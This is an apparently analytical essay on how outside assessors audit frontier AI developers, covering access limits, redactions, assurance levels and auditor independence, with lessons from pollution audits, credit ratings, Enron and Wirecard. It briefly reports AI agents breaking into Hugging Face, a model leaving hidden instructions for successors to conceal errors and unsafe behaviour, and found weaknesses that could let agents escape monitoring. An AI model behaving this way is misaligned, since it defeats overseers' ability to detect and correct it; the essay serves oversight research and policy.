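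In July the bill had support from both parties, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). When Saxena (2026) reported on the bill in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, one of the Republicans, Jay Obernolte, was still hoping for a committee hearing in November. Instead, his Democratic co-sponsor Trahan began rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues report that her version would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

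The original bill would probably have displaced Illinois's audit before it started, because the bill's limits on state law were aimed at SB 315, among others. Trahan's version might spare the audit, but Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that she had not released the full text. If neither version passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in a House and Senate that Democrats control.

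### What the companies promised the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. NPR reported that they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is broader in scope than SB 53, which lets a company decide how much to involve outsiders. It also covers Meta, which refused to sign the European code.

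But the accord sets no common standard for auditors, so each company can decide whether its auditor checks the company's own policy, tests its models or reviews something narrower. OpenAI links its embedded assessments to the accord, but Apollo Research's pilot would not by itself show whether OpenAI had followed its whole safety framework.

Nobody can enforce the accord in court. A company that falsely and publicly claimed to have an outside auditor might still face a case under consumer protection law. But a company that hired a lenient auditor and gave it a narrow task could truthfully say it had kept its promise.

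## How much outside assessors are allowed to see and publish

A developer can give an outside assessor broad access and still keep most of the evidence from the public. Anthropic did roughly this in autumn 2026, when it gave METR access to its research data and then removed from METR's report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, announced the same month as that report, limits which employees Apollo can talk to but gives it a clear right to tell readers what is missing.

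### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels so that readers could tell a light check from a thorough one. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers a broader range of risks across the company. An auditor at AAL-3 would make fewer assumptions and examine more of the company's systems and decision-making. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

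Suppose a developer claims that none of its models has tried to disable a monitor while working inside the company. An AAL-1 auditor might read the developer's list of incidents and interview the people who compiled it, but would have to trust that the list was complete. An AAL-2 auditor might search the monitoring records directly and check whether the monitor covered every team that used the model. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to establish that nobody had deleted records or run the model on machines the auditor didn't know about, and there is no reliable way to do that yet.

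Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They ask for access that can include the model's internals, its training, how the company divides its computing power, governance records and staff interviews, with more of each at higher levels.

A developer can change a model or the software around it at any time, so an auditor's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The paper therefore recommends periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automated checks in between. Most outside assessments so far have been one-time projects.

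The levels describe how confident the auditor can be. Readers may be able to check far less, since an auditor could in principle reach AAL-2 and publish only one paragraph. Brundage and colleagues placed METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic at AAL-1. The other levels below are rough estimates based on the level definitions, and neither Brundage and colleagues nor the assessors assigned them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

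In its first reviews of Anthropic, METR assessed arguments that the company had already written down. In the October 2025 review of the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. It also knew something about the models from having measured time horizons for several of them. But METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that was trying to game the review. It had to assume that Anthropic was being honest, and needing that assumption is much of what separates AAL-1 from the higher levels.

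On 12 March 2026 METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted copy and other materials, so METR could compare the company's private argument with the one the public would read. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. It reviewed the February version and a revised version from March, and published how its two reviews differed. Anthropic's June proposals to governments would make this kind of comparison a regular duty for evaluators.

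The next review was much less favourable. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger from automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

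METR could publish this criticism, which is decent evidence that its reviews were not just endorsements. Its access was still limited. The section drew on the survey, internal research tests, and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report. Both 2026 reviews probably belong at AAL-1, like the 2025 review, because they examined Anthropic's argument without independently investigating the company.

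### The Hugging Face investigation and the monitoring tests

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders had to work out what happened from the records the agents left. Two METR employees investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

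Three people could not read everything in that time. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they considered much less reliable than human researchers and worse at judgement. Greenblatt later said the agents' reports often left out key details, got things wrong, sounded too confident or were very hard to understand. He added that researchers lacked good ways to understand what a group of AI agents was trying to do.

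More days on site would have helped with the reading but not with the missing methods. This experience should also make people cautious about Brundage and colleagues' suggestion to let AI systems summarise or analyse material too sensitive for an auditor to see. Greenblatt and his colleagues could go back to the records, but an auditor who can't read the original may have no way to notice that a summary is wrong.

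METR's *Featured Research* lists the report under the title of a "brief independent investigation". The team examined one incident in depth but couldn't say much about the rest of OpenAI, so the investigation reaches AAL-1 at most on the assurance scale.

In a separate project between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system it uses to monitor its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that "never left the premises". They found several new weaknesses, including some that could have let agents escape monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood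 had not verified the fixes.

This engagement produced a more concrete result for the effort than any of the others. Two people found real faults in three weeks, partly because a monitoring system is easy to test, since the tester either gets past it or doesn't. METR had published a similar exercise on Anthropic's monitoring in March.

The publication terms were much worse than the access. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary in October, when the findings were about three months old and OpenAI had been expanding the system. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, although they could in some earlier work. Telling readers that OpenAI had removed something would have revealed almost nothing, even though a detailed account of how to escape a monitor should stay private. METR and Redwood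 said they expected more transparency in future.

### METR's study of AI research at Anthropic

METR saw much more of a developer's records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the faster AI progress accelerates, the faster the risks from advanced models increase.

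METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says Anthropic provided data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of the report, Anthropic also shared its own analyses of the acceleration and its forecasts for future models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, as well as an older one from 2022.

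One important measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it gave a wider range for this figure, saying it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would make what used to be a year's progress in about nine months, and at 3 times, in four months.

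METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about this number too. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and the pace would have been about 1.2 without it. Human researchers were still in charge and mostly used the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that AI systems working alone would soon contribute more.

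In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model gave a far higher figure, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, much as it had treated the survey in May. People had answered with little effort, and a gain in individual productivity doesn't mean an equal gain for the company. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for a training run to finish.

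METR also acknowledged problems with its estimate. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more kinds of research. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and wasn't confident in that conclusion.

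The access to unreleased models made a difference. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace. The internal models make that reading hard to defend. Including them also explains why METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, which did not include the newest models.

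Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public has METR's hesitant conclusion about them without the reasoning behind it. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they depended on redacted evidence. The German repost describes a table showing which important pieces of evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

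McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", worsening the danger that worries METR. This is a better reason for secrecy than most, because a full explanation of why Anthropic sped up would partly be instructions for doing the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

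A second independent reader could help without revealing anything to rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving an auditor's full report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, even when the public gets a redacted one. Another expert opinion would be especially valuable in this case because the evidence was hard to interpret. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's own team had some disagreements about it.

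Those disagreements could affect what Anthropic has to do under its own policy. Cotra, who works at METR, compared the study with the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to the policy. If Anthropic disagrees with Cotra, readers will have to choose between two interpretations of evidence they mostly can't see.

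On the assurance scale, the study falls between the first two levels. METR had the kind of access to non-public data that AAL-2 calls for and did not rely only on employees' accounts of how much AI had helped. But it studied one question, while an AAL-2 audit would examine risks across the company. McCandlish said the study began well before the company's embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it. That programme could lead to a broader assessment.

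### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

About seven weeks before it signed with OpenAI, Apollo Research set out what it wanted from a developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on 29 September, argued that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face problem by testing a finished model shortly before release, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks appear while a company uses a model internally, and they depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Apollo therefore asked for access equivalent to an employee's. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if assessors lacked access, resources or influence over the company's decisions.

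Apollo then accepted less than it had asked for. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, examining four claims about whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says they can use relevant code and datasets, results from reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for what it does), the available reasoning traces, and versions of models from partway through training. Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not because it might make the company look bad.

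The training records could be very useful. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An assessor who saw only the finished model might never learn that this had happened, or which rewards had encouraged it.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that somebody turned off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo could look for evidence in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistaken remark published as a finding, but it also lets the company keep a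 true statement out of the report if no record survives.

Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work is the best part of the agreement. Apollo will publish one report on what training rewarded and another on the remaining claims. Each will list any questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood had no such right when they tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer.

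METR's agreement concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying METR will be able to sample versions of the model from the run, records of what the model did, and the warnings from monitoring. METR would set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the run and the agreed limits. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another test of its monitoring.

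In October, METR proposed assessing the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. OpenAI says in a footnote that the agreed work will be "less expansive" than that proposal. METR had written that researchers doing independent experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Records alone might show that a model hid its mistakes more often late in training. METR could then use the training code to change the reward it suspected of causing this, repeat part of the training and see whether the behaviour went away.

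The other two agreements are narrower or vaguer. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests OpenAI runs on models late in their training, using only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training and help OpenAI's researchers fix unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns but report mainly to OpenAI's staff, so an assurance level would make little sense for its work.

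| Engagement | Team | Duration | Models and records | Access to staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR | Separate reviews published from October 2025 to May 2026 | Internal documents; an unredacted report for the March review | Interviews with key employees in 2025 | METR published its criticisms; the March review also covered redactions |
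| Hugging Face investigation | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six days on site | Records of the incident, read largely by AI agents | An OpenAI researcher served as technical contact | Public report with findings and methods, but no prompts or code |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | One each from METR and Redwood | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Broad public summary; OpenAI could redact, and the assessors could not disclose the redactions |
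| Study of AI research at Anthropic | METR | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Data on training and computing power; results for unreleased models | Interviews, plus informal staff polls | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions mattered |
| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic | Six from METR | Under way by mid-October 2026 | Work on company hardware | Office space at the company | Anthropic can remove security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary information |
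| Apollo at OpenAI | Six from Apollo | Four months | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Employees OpenAI has approved | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI | METR | First phase, one training run | Versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring warnings | Discussions with relevant staff as needed | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
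| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | First phase | Approved models and safety documents | Approved researchers | As for METR |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers from Goodfire | First phase | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Publishes some findings as the work progresses |

Apollo's pilot might come close to AAL-2 on the four claims it covers, because Apollo can examine training and internal use as well as finished models. OpenAI would still choose the models, periods and people involved. METR's planned assessment is similar in this respect. Neither will examine OpenAI as a whole, so AAL-1 with some features of AAL-2 is a fair provisional estimate for both.

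### The dispute over employee-like access

Many safety researchers think these terms fall far short of Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Her complaint about access to staff applies even to Apollo. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

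Messages show what employees thought at the time, perhaps including warnings that managers ignored. An employee in an interview already knows how things turned out and that an assessor is listening. Von Arx says, however, that employees help assessors find their blind spots, which works less well when the company has picked the employees.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list and use a formal process to get statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro quotes the company as saying that each assessor gets what its evaluation needs, which may include source code and discussions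 with the engineers responsible.

The argument had become more heated because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors really have employee-level access, rather than doing a specific job for the company. In his view, Altman's promise was an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI presents the November agreements as a first phase that it intends to build on.

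Companies dismiss people for many reasons, so the dismissals alone don't show that OpenAI wanted less scrutiny. Korbak may resent his former employer, but he also knew firsthand what outside investigators had needed. His main charge is about the terms of the agreements, and readers can judge it without knowing why he lost his job.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept its chief executive's promise. An ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking permission each time. The lack of an industry standard doesn't excuse OpenAI, because the critics are judging it by that promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what assessors examine. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he values the work and the choice of assessors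 and hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to what was promised.

OpenAI has a legitimate worry about leaks, partly because attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. These risks are good reasons for escorts, company laptops and some redactions, but a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose the interviewees, because it could let Apollo choose them and still control what information leaves the building.

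### What assessors can establish with limited access

An assessor can prove some claims false with limited access. The two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring needed only to find a way past it, and METR needed only to find a serious gap in Anthropic's argument about automated research. Outsiders already have enough access for this kind of work, which has been useful.

Showing that something has not happened is much harder than showing that it has. OpenAI claims that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single attempt found by Apollo would disprove this, however limited Apollo's access was. But if Apollo finds none, its conclusion covers only the models, periods and records it could examine, and an attempt may have happened elsewhere. Outside assessors do not yet see enough of any frontier developer to vouch for the company as a whole.

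Letting assessors choose what they examine would help, even if they saw no more material overall. Suppose 5% of the batches of OpenAI's monitoring records contain an attempt at subversion that a careful reader would recognise. An assessor who read 60 batches chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If OpenAI chose the 60, nobody could calculate the chance. Random selection would let an assessor draw conclusions about records it hadn't read, though it would probably miss a very rare event and would not help if the monitor had failed to record the attempt. METR's agreement with OpenAI partly allows this by letting METR set its own priorities, but only within a single training run.

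## Whether auditors stay independent when companies choose and pay them

An auditor with full access may still write a lenient report if the company can replace them next year. Illinois's law, the European code and the White House Accord all let the developer choose its assessor, and in Illinois the developer also pays. There is little direct evidence on how this affects AI evaluators, but there is more from other industries, and the best of it comes from factories in western India.

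### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the water and air, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the results unreliable, despite strict formal safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, audit teams had to requalify every two years, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A factory could still reportedly buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), well below the cost of taking the measurements.

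The economists worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 randomly chosen plants out of 473, and left the other 240 under the old rules. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, while the other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the fund tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

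Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported pollution readings within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Since the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, the experiment had not simply attracted more honest auditors.

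Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants that polluted far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. An AI developer would have less reason to respond to such a report if no authority could act on it.

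The experiment can't separate the effects of the changes, because the plants received them all together and there were too few plants to test each one separately. Pay for accuracy may have contributed, since reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when that pay began. But the economists didn't randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the same moment could have caused the rise.

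Duflo and colleagues also think the parts depend on one another. A factory that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, even if a fund pays the bill. An auditor assigned at random may still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings. The higher fee was probably not enough by itself either. They estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, but the average fee rose by only 21,000.

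The Gujarat experiment tested a common fund combined with random assignment and back-checks, so its results don't show whether a common fund, which Anthropic has suggested for AI, would work if developers could still choose their auditors. Rules on rotating auditors and striking them off had already failed in Gujarat, and some of the proposals for AI look a lot like those rules.

### Credit ratings that the borrower pays for

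A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower, called the issuer, usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

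Neither study changed who paid, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. Strobl and Xia's result is still fairly persuasive, because a difference in methods would not easily explain why two agencies disagree more when more business is at stake. Griffin and Tang's result suggests a different worry, that a firm can publish a wrong answer even when people who work there know the right one.

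Issuers could also shop around for ratings. According to Scholl, before the 2008 crisis, a bank that met resistance from one agency over a package of loans would take it to a more compliant one. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. This made it harder for issuers to withhold the fee until they got the rating they wanted, but they still chose the agency.

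### Enron, Wirecard and the 737 MAX

Enron, an American energy trader, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts in partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting and other services, which brought in slightly more than the audit in 2000. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk losing a valuable client. In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and created the oversight board on which the proposed "auditor of auditors" for AI is modelled. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea, and companies still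 pay their auditors.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in the Philippines, probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. For several of those years, EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of confirming the balance directly with the bank that supposedly held the money. A 2021 German law made listed companies change audit firms at least every ten years, tightened the limits on consulting, and made negligent auditors liable for larger sums. An auditor who accepts an AI developer's summary of its monitoring records is in much the same position as EY was, even if the auditor is honest.

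The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf, while Boeing paid and managed them. The 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development without key FAA officials knowing. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with that work. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX.

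An AI audit law that copied only the reforms made after Enron would leave out two ways a check can fail. Banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit would not have exposed Wirecard's missing cash. A rule on bank confirmations might have, but neither measure would have protected an engineer at Boeing from pressure by a manager.

### Applying the lessons to AI

An AI auditor would have far fewer clients than an accountant or a pollution auditor. In the first year of the experiment, Gujarat had 42 audit firms for 473 plants, so a firm that upset one plant lost perhaps a tenth of its work. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that there are five to ten American frontier developers. An AI auditor that served five of them would lose a fifth of its clients if one left, so it would have a reason to please each developer even if none threatened to leave. But people would notice if a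 frontier developer dismissed a well-known evaluator, whereas hardly anyone notices when a textile plant changes its auditor.

There are also few AI auditors, which makes them harder to punish. Andersen's clients left it after Enron, and Scholl says governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few remain. If only three groups can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, a regulator will hesitate to bar one. AFP reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

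The pace of AI development may be less of an obstacle to back-checks than it seems. Gujarat's second readings were useful because a factory's pollution usually doesn't change much in ten days. A developer can replace a model in that time, but it can also store an exact copy of the model and its records. A second team could then repeat a test months later under the original conditions, which pollution inspectors can't recreate.

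The lack of settled rules for AI audits is a bigger problem. Enron's and Wirecard's auditors worked under accounting standards, and pollution auditors in Gujarat had numerical limits to check against, such as 30 milligrams per litre for one common measure of water pollution. To be lenient, the Gujarat auditors had to invent numbers. An AI auditor could report every number truthfully and still be lenient by choosing an easy test, trying weak jailbreaks, or reading "substantially complied" generously. Bias would be hard to show without a correct result to compare with the report, so dependence on the client could do more damage in AI than it did in Gujarat.

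The Gujarat study also provides little evidence about what happens when an assessor works alongside a company's staff for months, perhaps eating lunch with them. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Their own study found that better incentives can make auditors more truthful, but those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant.

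### Who pays the AI evaluators

METR relies on donations. In August it announced roughly $71 million in commitments, listed in its *Updates*, to pay for risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems, among other work. It refuses money from frontier AI companies, as well as donations made by their employees or at those employees' direction. METR says its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AISI, and that it has a small contract with the European AI Office.

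METR takes no money from developers, but they give it what it describes as "significant" free use of their models, and they decide whether to let its staff in. A developer could withdraw both after a hostile report, so METR still depends on them. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May counts against the suspicion that it favours the company, though one unfavourable review can't rule it out.

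Donors can also bias evaluators towards alarm. Many people who fund research on AI catastrophes already worry about them, so an evaluator that kept finding little danger might have trouble raising another $71 million. Supporters of donated funding rarely mention this, perhaps because the pressure from developers is much more obvious.

Donations also have to cover salaries that can compete with the industry's. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR competes directly with frontier developers for the people it needs to hire. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

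Apollo Research, by contrast, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, as clients do in more established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the result and, outside its evaluation contracts, any grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. These rules prevent the crudest kinds of influence, but a company can still reward an evaluator it likes with another contract. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, also does some paid work for developers. It publishes a list of this work, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024, so readers can take those payments into account.

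The largest sums come from Anthropic's agreement with Accenture. Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. That would average at least $200 million a year from each, far more than METR has raised. The announcement does not include the amount Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate its models. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

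Accenture has a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic became one of Accenture's select strategic partners. TechInformed reported that, under the agreement, Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's Claude models and give tens of thousands of its developers Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture is therefore a large customer of the company it evaluates, and it also helps sell Anthropic's products. Unlike a small evaluator, it could easily survive losing the evaluation contract. But a harsh report might put its other business with Anthropic at risk, much as a harsh audit of Enron would have endangered Andersen's consulting fees.

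On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. They called for evaluators that are not owned or controlled by frontier developers, have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and accept no payment that depends on the findings. On an ordinary reading, Accenture fails the second condition. Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so it would have the same problem there.

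Anthropic is at least not relying on Accenture alone. The agreement is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and METR planned to fund its own part of the work. If Accenture's evaluators and METR separately examined some of the same claims, outsiders could compare a team that Anthropic pays with one that it doesn't, much as Strobl and Xia compared two rating agencies. A few disagreements would prove little, but if the paid team always reached more favorable conclusions over many comparisons, the pattern would be hard to explain without bias.

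### Former employees and their shares

People who understand frontier models often learned about them by working at a frontier developer. Barnes and Brundage, for example, both used to work at OpenAI. Evaluation organisations would be much less competent without them. But former employees may be reluctant to criticise old friends, or too eager to criticise an employer they left in anger. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer later also has a reason to avoid offending it.

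Shares create a more concrete conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their shares until a certain period has passed. Suppose a researcher joins an evaluator while holding $2 million of shares in a former employer. A report that delayed the employer's next model could cost the researcher more than a year's salary, and the researcher might not be able to remove the conflict by selling the shares.

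Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of its evaluations of that company. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Apollo's rule is stricter and probably the better one to apply to people who write the conclusions, though it may exclude the person who knows the company best. As a compromise, that person could explain the company's systems to the team but take no part in the judgement or the drafting.

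### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | No single client controls the auditor's income | Developers may influence the fund or still choose the auditor | Gujarat's central fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | Developers can't shop for a lenient auditor | Few qualified candidates; political pressure on the regulator | Random assignment in Gujarat, by researchers working with the regulator |
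| Cooling-off periods | Auditors can't bargain for a job or judge their own recent work | Shares, friendships and repeat contracts | American auditors must wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at a client |
| Re-audits | Careless or false test results may come to light | Judgements with no agreed answer; more people see secrets | Back-checks in Gujarat |
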